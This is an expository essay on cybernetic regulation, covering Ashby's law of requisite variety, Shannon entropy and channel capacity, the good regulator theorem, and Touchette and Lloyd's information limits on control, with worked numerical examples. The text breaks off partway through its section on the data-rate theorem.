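# Requisite variety and the capacity of human institutions to regulate automated systems

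## What cyberneticians mean by regulation and variety

According to the law of requisite variety, a theorem from cybernetics, a regulator's range of responses limits how steadily it can hold an outcome. Cybernetics is the study of how systems such as heating circuits, animals and firms move towards a goal and stay there despite disturbances. *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001) traces the name to the Greek for "steersman" and adds that Plato, and later Ampère, used it for the science of effective government. The mathematician Norbert Wiener revived the word in 1948 for the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

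W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), who stated the law, was an English psychiatrist and directed research at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester. He wanted to explain how a body or a brain survives in surroundings that could kill it, and hoped the answer would help doctors treat patients. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) requires little more than school algebra, because he works with finite sets of possibilities that a reader can count.

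Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British consultant and operational researcher whose work included steel production, applied the question to organisations. He asked what a company or public service must have inside it to survive when its environment changes. His viable system model describes the functions he thought every such organisation needs.

### The parts of a regulated system

Suppose the owner of a room wants to keep it between 19 and 21 degrees Celsius through the winter. The room's temperature is the essential variable, a quantity that must stay within limits for regulation to succeed. The band from 19 to 21 degrees is the set of acceptable outcomes. A disturbance is any event, such as a frost, an open window or a hot oven, that would move the temperature out of that band if nothing countered it. The regulator is whatever selects the responses to disturbances, here a thermostat that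 switches a heater on and off.

The regulator has to take as given everything that lies between the disturbance and the outcome, such as the volume of air, the walls and the physics of heat. Ashby calls this part the table, because one could write it out with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in every cell. He labels the disturbance D, the regulator R, the table T and the essential variables E.

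By his test, a regulator is good if its results give little sign of the disturbances acting on it. Suppose a buyer tries two water-baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. The buyer prefers the bath whose temperature stays nearly flat over the one whose temperature varies, because nobody could work out from the flat record when heat or cold had reached the bath. Similarly, a person in a well-regulated room with the blinds drawn can't tell what the weather is like.

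Ashby assumes throughout that somebody or something has already fixed the goal that defines the acceptable band. A cat, for example, must keep dry, while a fish must keep wet. His methods can therefore help determine whether an agency could hold air pollution below a given limit, but not what that limit should be.

The goal of a device can differ from the goal of the person who installed it. *Reflections on Cybernetics* borrows the cybernetician Gordon Pask's distinction between the purpose *for* a device and the purpose *in* it. The owner's purpose for a thermostat is a comfortable room. The purpose in the thermostat is to remove any difference between a set value and a thermometer reading. If someone hangs the thermometer above a radiator, the difference can stay at zero while the rest of the room is cold.

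### Acting on the threat or on the error

Thick walls also steady the temperature, but they absorb disturbances passively, without the regulator selecting a response. Cyberneticians call this buffering. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward*, also by Heylighen and Joslyn, explains that insulation damps fluctuations but cannot by itself keep a room above the average outside temperature. Keeping the room warmer than that requires active regulation.

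In feedforward control, the regulator responds to a disturbance before the essential variable changes. For example, a second sensor on the outside wall could start the heater when the air outdoors cools, before the room does. Ashby's example is a mouse that reaches its hole before the cat's claws strike.

An ordinary thermostat works by feedback, which Ashby calls error control. It responds to a deviation that has already happened. Its thermometer is indoors, so the heater comes on only after the room has cooled a little. Institutions use both feedback and feedforward. An agency uses feedforward when it examines a drug before anyone may sell it, and feedback when it recalls a drug after reports of harm.

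Feedforward could in principle be free of error, but it depends on a forecast. If an outdoor sensor starts the heater on a cold evening when somebody has just lit the oven, the room overheats. Principia Cybernetica Web adds that even a few such mistakes accumulate over time if nothing checks the result.

Feedback does check the result, but *An Introduction to Cybernetics* argues briefly that such error control can never be perfect. The thermostat gets information about the weather only through the room's temperature, so the steadier it keeps that temperature, the less information it receives. If it held the temperature exactly constant, the thermometer would show the same figure in all weather and the thermostat would have nothing to respond to.

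A thermostat responds only after the temperature has changed, but rooms cool gradually, so a sensitive one can detect a drop of a tenth of a degree and use that small error to prevent a large one. This method works poorly when a disturbance arrives all at once, or so quickly that it does damage before the regulator can correct for it, as a bullet does.

Regulation also depends on speed. Ashby's basic scheme, in which a regulator meets each disturbance with the right response, assumes that the response is complete before the outcome begins to take shape. He notes that many real regulators cannot manage this and must either speed up the flow of information or accept imperfect regulation.

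### Variety as a count

A regulator has to be ready for events that may never happen, so Ashby needed a way to measure a set of possibilities. He defined the variety of a set as the number of distinguishable elements in it. The series c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve entries but a variety of three, because its only distinct elements are a, b and c.

Ashby also uses "variety" to mean the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct elements, measured in bits. One bit is the variety of a single yes-or-no distinction. Three elements have a variety of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and a pack of 52 cards has about 5.7 bits. With logarithms, one can add where one would otherwise multiply. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex, while his wife can distinguish sex but not breed. His variety is 3 bits and hers is 1 bit, so together they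 have 4 bits and can distinguish sixteen kinds of chick.

The varieties of separate parts, measured in bits, can be added only when the parts vary independently. A British traffic signal has three lamps, each lit or unlit, so eight combinations are possible (3 bits), but drivers see only four of them (2 bits). Ashby calls such a shortfall constraint. Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a berry that is either small and green or large and red. Its size and colour together carry one bit instead of two, because anyone who knows the size can predict the colour. Constraint makes prediction possible, and a regulator that can predict has an easier job.

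The count also depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, has 64 settings. An observer too far away to tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36, because "left up, right down" looks the same as "left down, right up". Ashby concludes that variety is not an intrinsic property of a set, and that stating it properly may require specifying which distinctions the observer can make.

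The measured variety of the air in the heated room depends on the thermometer. Between 15.0 and 24.9 degrees, a thermometer that reads only whole degrees distinguishes ten temperatures (3.3 bits), and one that reads tenths distinguishes a hundred (6.6 bits). A claim that one system has more variety than another therefore means little until somebody states which differences count. For regulation, the differences that matter are those that call for different responses, so two draughts that need the same ten minutes of heating can be counted as one disturbance.

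### Entropy and mutual information

A plain count treats a daily event and a once-a-century event alike. Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory, supplied a measure that takes account of how often each possibility occurs. Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), was concerned with reproducing at one place a message selected at another, and for that an engineer needs to know how uncertain the receiver is before the message arrives. The entropy of a variable X is that uncertainty, averaged over the possible values:

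H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the value x, and the sum runs over all the values. Entropy is zero when one value is certain. It is greatest when all values are equally likely, and then it equals the variety in bits. Suppose the four traffic signals last 25, 5, 25 and 5 seconds. A motorist who arrives at a random moment meets them with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.08, 0.42 and 0.08. The entropy is then about 1.65 bits, compared with a variety of 2 bits. Ashby gets 1.63 because he rounds the probabilities first.

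Ashby warns that nobody can calculate an entropy over an incomplete list of possibilities, since the probabilities must add up to one. It is easy to list the possible states of a traffic signal but hard to list every disturbance that might affect an economy, so figures in bits for cases like the economy deserve some suspicion.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty that remains about X, on average, once one knows Y. The difference between the two quantities is the mutual information:

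I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information between X and Y is how much learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. If the two kinds of berry are equally common, their size and colour share one bit of mutual information. A coin toss and the colour of a berry share none.

### A noisy channel in numbers

A channel is anything through which the state of one thing affects the state of another. Ashby defines it only by behaviour, so it needs no visible wire. When a person multiplies two large numbers on paper, for example, one region of the brain communicates with another partly through the hand, the pencil marks and the eye.

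Let the outdoor sensor send the thermostat one of two symbols, "frost" or "mild", each half the time. The wire is faulty, and one symbol in a hundred arrives as the other. Before a symbol arrives, the uncertainty about what the sensor sent is H(X) = 1 bit. After "frost" arrives, the probability is 0.99 that the sensor sent "frost" and 0.01 that it sent "mild". The remaining uncertainty is

H(X|Y) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.081 bits

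and it is the same after "mild". The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.081, or about 0.919 bits per symbol. An error rate of one per cent costs eight per cent of the information, because the receiver does not know which symbols are the wrong ones. *Noise and Information Theory*, which works the same sum and calls the remaining uncertainty the equivocation, prints 0.81 through a slipped decimal point.

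How much gets through also depends on how the sender uses the channel. If nine symbols in ten are "mild", the source has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, and about 0.413 bits of that reach the thermostat. Channel capacity is the mutual information at its greatest, over all the ways of choosing the input probabilities:

C = max I(X;Y)

For this wire the maximum comes when both symbols are equally frequent, so the capacity is 0.919 bits per symbol. Shannon proved that suitable coding can bring reliable communication as close to the capacity as one likes, and that no coding can exceed it. The same calculation for other error rates gives these figures:

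| Symbols that arrive wrong | Uncertainty left (bits) | Capacity (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| all | 0 | 1 |

At a 50% error rate, the output is no better than a coin toss. When every symbol arrives wrong, the receiver can reverse each one and recover the whole message.

Capacity per second is capacity per symbol multiplied by the number of symbols per second. A sensor that sends one symbol a minute over the faulty wire can deliver at most 0.92 bits a minute, and one that sends a symbol every second can deliver at most about 55 bits a minute. A slow channel can therefore carry too little information even if it has almost no noise.

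Regulation and communication use the same measures for opposite purposes. A telephone engineer wants the variety at one end of the line to reappear at the other. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* contrasts this with control, which prevents the environment's variety from reaching the system. A thermostat, for example, needs a good channel from the weather or the room so that as little as possible of the weather's variety reaches the people indoors.

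A thermostat regulates one quantity that drifts slowly, and it needs only two responses. Ashby's railway signalman has a harder task. Several trains approach his section at once, the disturbance is the whole pattern of their arrival, and he has to set the signals and points before they get there. An institution that supervises markets, power grids or automated machinery is closer to the signalman, but it has to regulate far more things in much less time. What does such an institution need to keep an outcome within limits?

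## What the law of requisite variety proves

### Ashby's game

Ashby derives the law from a game between two players, D and R, who can both see a table. D picks a row, then R, knowing D's choice, picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome, and R wins if it is the outcome R wanted. D represents the disturbances and R represents the regulator.

In Ashby's first example, each player has three moves, and every row contains all three outcomes, a, b and c. R can therefore get whichever outcome it wants every time. His second table has five rows and four columns. There, R can still always get a, but it cannot get b if D picks the third row, and it cannot guarantee c.

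The result thus depends on how the outcomes are arranged as well as on how many moves each player has. To isolate the effect of the number of moves, Ashby requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column. If the regulator keeps to one response, different disturbances then lead to different outcomes. A room with the heater permanently off comes close to this, since each kind of weather produces its own indoor temperature.

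### The limit in counts

Suppose there are |D| disturbances and |R| responses, and the regulator has a rule that assigns a response to each disturbance. If there are more disturbances than responses, at least one response has to serve several disturbances. However the regulator shares them out, some response must serve |D|/|R| disturbances or more. Under Ashby's condition, those disturbances all lead to different outcomes. Therefore

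number of outcomes ≥ |D| / |R|

A small table of four disturbances and four responses illustrates the limit. Each set is numbered from 0 to 3, and the outcome of disturbance d and response r is (d + r) mod 4, the remainder after dividing their sum by 4.

| | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| d = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| d = 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| d = 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

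No column contains the same number twice, so the condition holds. A regulator that always plays 0 gets all four outcomes. If it can play either 0 or 1, it can play 1 against disturbances 0 and 2, and 0 against disturbances 1 and 3. The outcomes are then 1, 1, 3 and 3. That is two distinct outcomes, the fewest any rule could achieve with two responses, since 4/2 = 2.

A third response does not help in this table. The lower limit falls to 4/3, but the number of outcomes must be whole, so at least two remain. With all four responses, the regulator can hold the outcome at 0 by playing 0, 3, 2 and 1 against disturbances 0, 1, 2 and 3. It can also hold the outcome at 1, 2 or 3. Ashby points out that such a regulator gives complete control to whoever sets its target, because that person can get any outcome, or any sequence of outcomes, despite the disturbances.

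With variety in bits, division becomes subtraction:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(E) is the variety of the outcomes. Ashby summarized the law as "only variety can destroy variety". In the example, the four disturbances have a variety of 2 bits. Two responses (1 bit) leave at least 1 bit of variety in the outcomes, and four responses (2 bits) can leave none.

Most regulators can accept more than one outcome. Under Ashby's condition, a regulator that faces |D| disturbances and can accept m outcomes needs at least |D|/m responses. An institution that faces 1,000 disturbances and can accept 50 outcomes therefore needs at least 20 responses.

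Ashby shows that this simple game can represent many complications of real regulation. A single move by D can stand for several disturbances that arrive together, such as the traffic and gusts of wind that a cyclist meets. One can also count unpredictable interference with the table itself, or variation in the system's starting state, as part of D. But each addition lengthens the list of disturbances. Two independent sources with ten states each make a hundred combinations, and the regulator may need a different response to each.

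### The limit in entropies

Ashby gives a second proof in terms of Shannon's entropy. The condition on the columns becomes

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R)

In words, once one knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The rest of the proof takes a few lines of algebra. The uncertainty about the disturbance and the response together is the same whichever of them one learns first, so

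H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

By the condition, replacing H(D|R) with H(E|R) can only make the right-hand side larger or leave it unchanged:

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R)

The right-hand side is now the joint uncertainty about the response and the outcome. This can never exceed H(R) + H(E), the sum of their separate uncertainties. Putting that sum in its place and subtracting H(R) from both sides gives the law:

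H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

H(E) is the uncertainty of the outcome, which the regulator tries to reduce, and H(D) is the uncertainty of the disturbances. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response when the disturbance is known, and it is zero if the regulator follows a fixed rule. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* interprets H(R|D) as the regulator's ignorance of which action to choose. It credits the cyberneticist Aulin with adding the term to the law, though the term already appears in the entropy proof Ashby published in 1956.

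H(R) measures how varied the regulator's responses are in practice. A response that the regulator never uses adds nothing to it, so an agency with twenty legal powers that only ever sends warning letters counts as having one response. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly distinguishes intrinsic variety (what a system can do) from effective variety (what it will do), and argues that Ashby's law concerns effective variety.

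If the four disturbances in the table above are equally likely, H(D) is 2 bits. The table below compares the limit with the actual result for several regulators.

| Regulator's rule | H(R), in bits | Uncertainty about the response, given the disturbance | Lower limit on H(E) | Actual H(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same response | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two responses, best rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
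| Four responses, best rule | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four responses, chosen at random | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The regulator that picks responses at random uses as many of them as the perfect one, but its outcomes vary as much as if it had done nothing, because its responses have no connection with the disturbances.

A regulator can have low outcome entropy and still fail. One that holds the outcome at 3 when its owner wanted 0 has an H(E) of zero and misses its target every time. Entropy is also an average, so rare events hardly affect it. Suppose disturbance 0 occurs 97% of the time and each of the other three occurs 1% of the time. H(D) is then about 0.24 bits. A regulator that always plays 0 has the same outcome entropy, but it misses its target 3% of the time. If a single miss would be a disaster, the version of the law stated in counts is the better guide.

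### The buffering term

Ashby then relaxes his condition. Suppose the same outcome can appear up to k times in a column. One response can then turn as many as k disturbances into the same outcome, and the number of outcomes can fall as low as |D| divided by k × |R|. In bits, this takes a further K = log₂ k off the limit. The entropy proof changes in the same way. Its condition becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K, and the same algebra gives

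H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

Principia Cybernetica Web identifies K with buffering, such as the effect of thick walls on a room. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) applies the law to the ageing body. It calls this four-term version the extended form of the law and traces it to work Aulin-Ahmavaara published in 1979. In this version, a regulator can improve its results by having more actions, knowing better which action to take, or relying on more buffering.

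Suppose thick walls add buffering to the table by reducing the four outcomes to two. Outcomes 0 and 1 both become "mild", and outcomes 2 and 3 both become "cold". Each column now contains "mild" twice and "cold" twice, so k is 2 and K is 1 bit. A regulator that never changes its response now gets two outcomes instead of four, which matches the formula, 2 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 1 bit.

With two responses the limit falls to 2 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so it may be possible to hold the room at "mild" all the time. A regulator with responses 0 and 2 can do it by playing 0 against disturbances 0 and 1, and 2 against disturbances 2 and 3. A regulator with responses 0 and 1 has the same one bit of variety but can't do it, because disturbance 2 makes the room cold whichever response it plays.

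### The regulator as a channel

H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between the responses and the disturbances, so the law can also take this form:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − K

Apart from buffering, a regulator can reduce uncertainty about the outcome by at most the amount of information its responses carry about the disturbance. This mutual information between disturbance and responses can't exceed the capacity of the channel from the disturbance through the regulator. This is why Ashby says a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

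Suppose a regulator has all four responses in the original table, without the thick walls, but its sensor can tell only whether the disturbance is in the pair 0 and 1 or the pair 2 and 3. The sensor delivers one bit, so at least one bit of uncertainty must remain in the outcome. The regulator can reach that limit by using response 0 against the first pair and response 2 against the second, which leaves outcomes 0 and 1. Its other two responses can't reduce the uncertainty further unless the sensor improves.

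A regulator can be limited by what it can do as well as by what it can observe. Ashby's examples include a driver who can't see through a wet windscreen and a ship with a stuck rudder. In one of his exercises, a general receives 576,000 bits a day through ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at 2 bits a letter. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, so his orders can carry at most 360,000 bits of regulation a day, however good the reports are.

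Another exercise concerns a ship whose telegraph from the bridge to the engine room can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds, and whose wheel can take one of fifty positions every second. Together they carry about 6.3 bits a second. Since ships normally manage with these controls, Ashby asks the reader to estimate an upper limit on the variety of the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten them. But the answer of 6.3 bits a second relies on his condition. If the same rudder position works for many different gusts, a ship can cope with more variety than its controls can carry.

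Ashby saw that his law resembled the tenth theorem in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon imagines an observer who can see both the message sent and the version, with errors, that arrives. The observer reports the errors to the receiver over a second line, the correction channel. The theorem determines how much capacity this channel needs.

The correction channel needs a capacity at least equal to the equivocation, the uncertainty about the original message that remains once the faulty version has arrived. Suitable coding then lets the receiver correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, which is impossible with less capacity. The faulty sensor wire had an equivocation of about 0.081 bits per symbol. If it carried 1,000 symbols a second, the observer would need a correction channel of about 81 bits a second to tell the receiver which symbols are wrong.

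Ashby matches his law to Shannon's theorem part by part. Shannon's noise corresponds to the disturbance and the correction channel to the regulator. The message corresponds to a constant, because the outcome a regulator is meant to "transmit" does not change. Ashby sketched this comparison in 1956 and devoted a 1958 paper to it, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, where he recalls noticing the connection only after he had found his law. In a definition that appears in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory*, the cybernetician Klaus Krippendorff calls the theorem "an isomorph" of the law, meaning that the two have the same structure.

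The algebra supports the comparison between Ashby's law and Shannon's theorem only for the half of the theorem that says too small a correction channel must fail. Shannon proves that the uncertainty left after correction is at least the equivocation minus the entropy of the correction signal. Ashby's law has the same form, with the variety of the disturbance replacing the equivocation and the variety of the regulator replacing the entropy of the correction signal.

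Shannon's theorem also proves that meeting its capacity requirement is sufficient, because the engineer can design a code that uses the capacity well. The law of requisite variety has no counterpart to this result. A regulator cannot choose the table of outcomes it has to work with, and the earlier example with responses 0 and 1 shows that a regulator can fail even when its variety meets the limit.

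### When one response meets many disturbances

Ashby's condition often does not hold in practice, because one response can be right for many different disturbances. Suppose a head teacher has two responses available for keeping everybody in a school safe.

| Disturbance | Evacuate | Stay inside |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in the kitchen | safe | harmed |
| Gas leak in the laboratory | safe | harmed |
| Bomb threat | safe | harmed |
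| Violent storm | harmed | safe |
| Toxic smoke from a nearby factory | harmed | safe |

The school faces five disturbances and has one acceptable outcome, "safe". It would need five responses if Ashby's original condition held, but two are enough because "safe" appears three times in one column and twice in the other.

This suggests another way to define requisite variety. Each disturbance has a list of responses that lead to an acceptable outcome. The requisite variety is the size of the smallest set of responses that includes at least one from every list. For the school it is two, because neither response works against all five disturbances alone. If a third response worked against all five, the requisite variety would be one. Shutting down a machine is close to such a response when every fault that matters requires the machine to be running.

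The covering-set definition agrees with Ashby's count where his condition holds. If m outcomes are acceptable and none appears twice in a column, each response works against at most m disturbances, so any covering set has at least |D|/m responses. More generally, if no response works against more than c disturbances, the regulator needs at least |D|/c responses. For the school, |D|/c is 5/3, so it needs at least two.

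The buffering term also covers the school, where an outcome appears up to three times in a column, so k is 3. But nothing in the school absorbs the disturbance passively, as a thick wall would. K depends only on how often outcomes repeat, and they can also repeat because one response works against several disturbances, so "buffering" is too narrow a name for what K measures.

Principia Cybernetica Web says that a common version of the law, that a regulator must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, "does not hold in general." Its example is a bacterium searching for food and avoiding poisons. The bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. It still copes with a great many dangers and opportunities, because moving on is usually a good enough response to a bad place.

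The loose version is still in use. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, states that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise every disturbance. The school is a counterexample, and so is a thermostat, which has two responses but copes with many kinds of weather. The same work says that any disturbance entropy above the channel's capacity must appear in the output. That follows only if different disturbances produce different outcomes when the response is fixed. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) makes the same assumption when it says that, with a fixed regulator, all the entropy of the disturbances reappears in the outcome. The assumption holds for only some tables, so anyone who applies the law has to check it.

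*Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of one of Ashby's later papers, says that many references to the law distort what Ashby wrote or have little connection with it. Ashby's own examples may be partly to blame. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, often described as total, amounted in terms of regulation to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that the future would have to test this claim. The claim goes further than the theorem, because a single order, such as a curfew, can settle the outcome of many different local situations. To show that a dictator's variety as one man limits his regulation, one would first have to show that the situations he faces require different orders.

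The two definitions also suggest different advice. Principia Cybernetica Web argues that a system should make its own variety as large as possible because it could face an unlimited variety of disturbances. A designer who thinks in terms of covering sets would first look for responses that work against many disturbances, including ones nobody has listed. But a large repertoire is harder to choose from, and a broad response, such as evacuating a school, is clumsy for a small problem.

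### Is the law a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argued that Ashby's principle is "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". In his view, people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it and may miss options when they design a controller. He accepted that adding variety can be the right strategy in particular situations.

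Ashby wrote that the law of requisite variety "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it to the statement that four objects can form a square while three cannot. He also admitted that it is trite in simple cases. For example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all need different exposures and distances obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

A statement that is true by logic alone can still be useful, because it rules out designs. Suppose an engineer offers a controller with two responses for the four-by-four table above and promises to hold the outcome at a single value. The buyer can reject the offer without a trial, because two responses are too few however good the electronics are. Ashby thought the law would be useful in systems too large for intuition, where nobody can see at a glance that there are too few responses.

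Dewhurst's point about missed options is harder to dismiss. A designer who believes a controller must match its disturbances one for one will keep adding responses when thicker insulation or one versatile response would do the job more cheaply. This mistake comes from the slogan, not the theorem, in which K covers both possibilities.

The table is the empirical part of any application of the law. Somebody has to find out which disturbances occur, which responses exist, what outcome each combination produces, and how often one response works for several disturbances. If two people disagree about whether a regulator has enough variety, they must agree on these facts before the theorem can settle the question.

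### Why enough variety may still fail

Even with an agreed table, the law gives only a lower limit. A regulator with less variety than this will fail, but meeting the limit doesn't guarantee success. Some disturbances may have no remedy. In Ashby's table with five rows and four columns, R can use its four responses to get outcome a every time, but can never secure c with them. A regulator may also have enough responses but the wrong ones, like the regulator that had responses 0 and 1 when it needed 0 and 2.

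A regulator can also have the right responses and choose badly among them. If the photographer set the camera at random, only about one picture in twenty would come out well, and a camera with more settings would make the odds worse. Principia Cybernetica Web notes that the more actions a regulator has, the more it must know to pick the right one. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem about that knowledge, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The regulator must also choose in time, which it always does in the game.

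## What a regulator must know, and how fast

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to determine whether a designer can regulate a complex system without first making a model of it. One of their examples is an airport, where the system's events, S, include the positions of aircraft and their remaining fuel, and the regulator's events, R, take place in the control tower. Each pairing of an event in S with an event in R determines an outcome in a third set, Z.

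Conant and Ashby assume that the events in S occur with fixed probabilities. They describe a regulator by the probability that it gives each response r when the system is in state s, and they call it optimal if it minimizes the outcome entropy H(Z). By their theorem, the simplest optimal regulators follow a mapping h from S to R, so each state s leads to one definite response, h(s).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting probability towards the more common one, so it was not optimal. For example, suppose an airport's flights are on time on 70% of days and late on 30%. On the 20% of days with fog, the controllers toss a coin to choose between a response that keeps flights on time and one that makes them late. The outcome entropy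 is 0.88 bits. If they always chose the first response, flights would be on time on 80% of days and the entropy would fall to 0.72 bits.

An optimal regulator may have several responses to one state with the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without changing H(Z), which leaves a mapping. Conant and Ashby concede that a regulator with the spare responses can be just as successful, but call it unnecessarily complex. They also allow the probabilities in S to drift slowly, in which case the best mapping drifts too. They conclude that good regulation requires making a model, and that the brain must therefore model its environment.

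The theorem supports a much weaker claim, because a mapping can be very crude. The school's best rule has two responses for five dangers, and it counts as a model of those dangers although it gives the same response to a fire and a bomb threat. Even a rule that always gives the same response is a mapping.

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, suggests that the theorem's original paper has the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he has seen. He objects that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. The proof shows only that the regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out the state and then used it to choose a response. A table of inputs and responses that contains no model of the system could behave the same way. Another forum post, *thoughts on the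 good regulator theorem*, calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

Conant and Ashby also begin with a set of good outcomes, but their proof judges a regulator by whether it keeps the entropy of outcomes low. A regulator that misses its target every time can therefore still count as good if it always misses in the same way.

Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding a memory. His regulator first receives some data about the system and stores a summary of them. Later it receives a second piece of information, which determines the problem it has to solve, and only then does it act. A health agency, for example, might collect case reports all winter before it learns whether it must order vaccine, open wards or close a school. Wentworth shows that such a regulator must contain a model if four conditions hold:

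- It makes the best possible decisions.
- Its information arrives in more than one part, so it has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
- It stores as little as it can without making its decisions worse.
- The later problems are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them.

The summary must then hold exactly the probability that the data imply for each state the system could be in. If two sets of data imply the same probabilities, the best plan is the same for both, and a summary of minimum size cannot distinguish them. If they imply different probabilities, some later problem requires different actions, so the summary has to distinguish them. A thermostat does not meet the fourth condition because it only ever has one problem to solve, but a health agency comes closer to meeting it.

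Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that many simulated creatures perform tasks with no apparent model inside them. Their paper, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, shows that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. On this account, the model may be part of the observer's description, and an engineer who examined the agent's internals might not find one.

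A model also goes out of date. In *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary on Conant and Ashby's article, Crutchfield connects the article with later work on nonlinear dynamics and names chaos as one reason complex systems are hard to predict. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until a forecast is useless, so even a regulator that knows the system's laws perfectly must keep measuring it.

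### How much a measurement can help

The physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd found a limit on what measurement can achieve. They compare two kinds of control. An open-loop controller acts without regard to the system's current state, like a handbrake. A closed-loop controller measures the state and chooses its action accordingly. Let X be the state before the action, X′ the state after it, and C the action the controller selects. Let F be the largest reduction in entropy that any fixed action can achieve. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

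H(X) − H(X′) ≤ F + I(X;C)

Each bit of information the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what open-loop control could remove.

A second paper, Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short proof. Once the controller has taken its reading, it applies one fixed action to the remaining uncertainty, which averages H(X) − I(X;C). The action can remove at most F bits, so the final uncertainty is at least H(X) − I(X;C) − F. Because a reading changes which states are likely, F must be the largest reduction over every starting distribution, not just the original one.

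Their example is a one-bit system, a switch that is at 0 or 1 with equal probability. The controller wants the switch at 0 and can either flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, either action leaves the switch equally likely to be at 0 or 1, so F is zero. With a perfect sensor, the controller gathers one bit, flips the switch only when it is at 1, and removes the whole bit of uncertainty.

If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it delivers 0.531 bits. The controller then leaves the switch in the wrong position 10% of the time, so 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain. The reduction is 0.531 bits, exactly the limit.

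A controller can also gather information and gain nothing from it. If the switch starts at 1 only 10% of the time, its entropy is 0.469 bits before the controller acts. The same faulty sensor delivers about 0.21 bits. If the controller flips the switch whenever the sensor reads 1, then in 10% of cases the switch still ends at 1, the same as if the controller had done nothing.

A third action that sets the switch to 0 whatever its position raises F to one bit, so the controller needs no sensor. The term K in Ashby's law describes the same effect, and it equals F when the disturbance and the response together determine the outcome. If a fixed response turns at most k disturbances into the same outcome, it can remove at most log₂ k bits, and it removes that many when those k disturbances are equally likely and no others occur. When F equals K, Touchette and Lloyd's bound is Ashby's law in its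 channel form, where X is the disturbance and C is the response.

Touchette and Lloyd's version also covers systems in which every available action increases uncertainty. They apply it to the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic values, where the controller can only make small adjustments to one parameter. Each permitted setting multiplies a small uncertainty by some factor at every step. If the smallest factor is 2^λ, then F is −λ, and the controller must gather at least λ bits per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. In their simulation, a controller that switched on at step 50 held the value near its target, and the chaos returned as soon as the controller switched off at step 150.

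Entropy is a poor measure of success when large errors matter more than small ones. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the bound to a wider class of costs, and applies related measures to reducing drag in a turbulent flow. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) measures how fast information flows from a system's state to the control actions, and relates that rate to the entropy rate of the system's motion without control.

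### The data-rate theorem

For linear systems, control engineers know the exact rate. A system is linear if each step multiplies its deviation from the target by a fixed matrix. In the simplest case, the deviation has several independent components, and the matrix multiplies each by its own number, called an eigenvalue. A component with an eigenvalue of 0.5 halves at every step and shrinks toward zero without intervention, while one with an eigenvalue of 2 doubles at every step and makes the system unstable.

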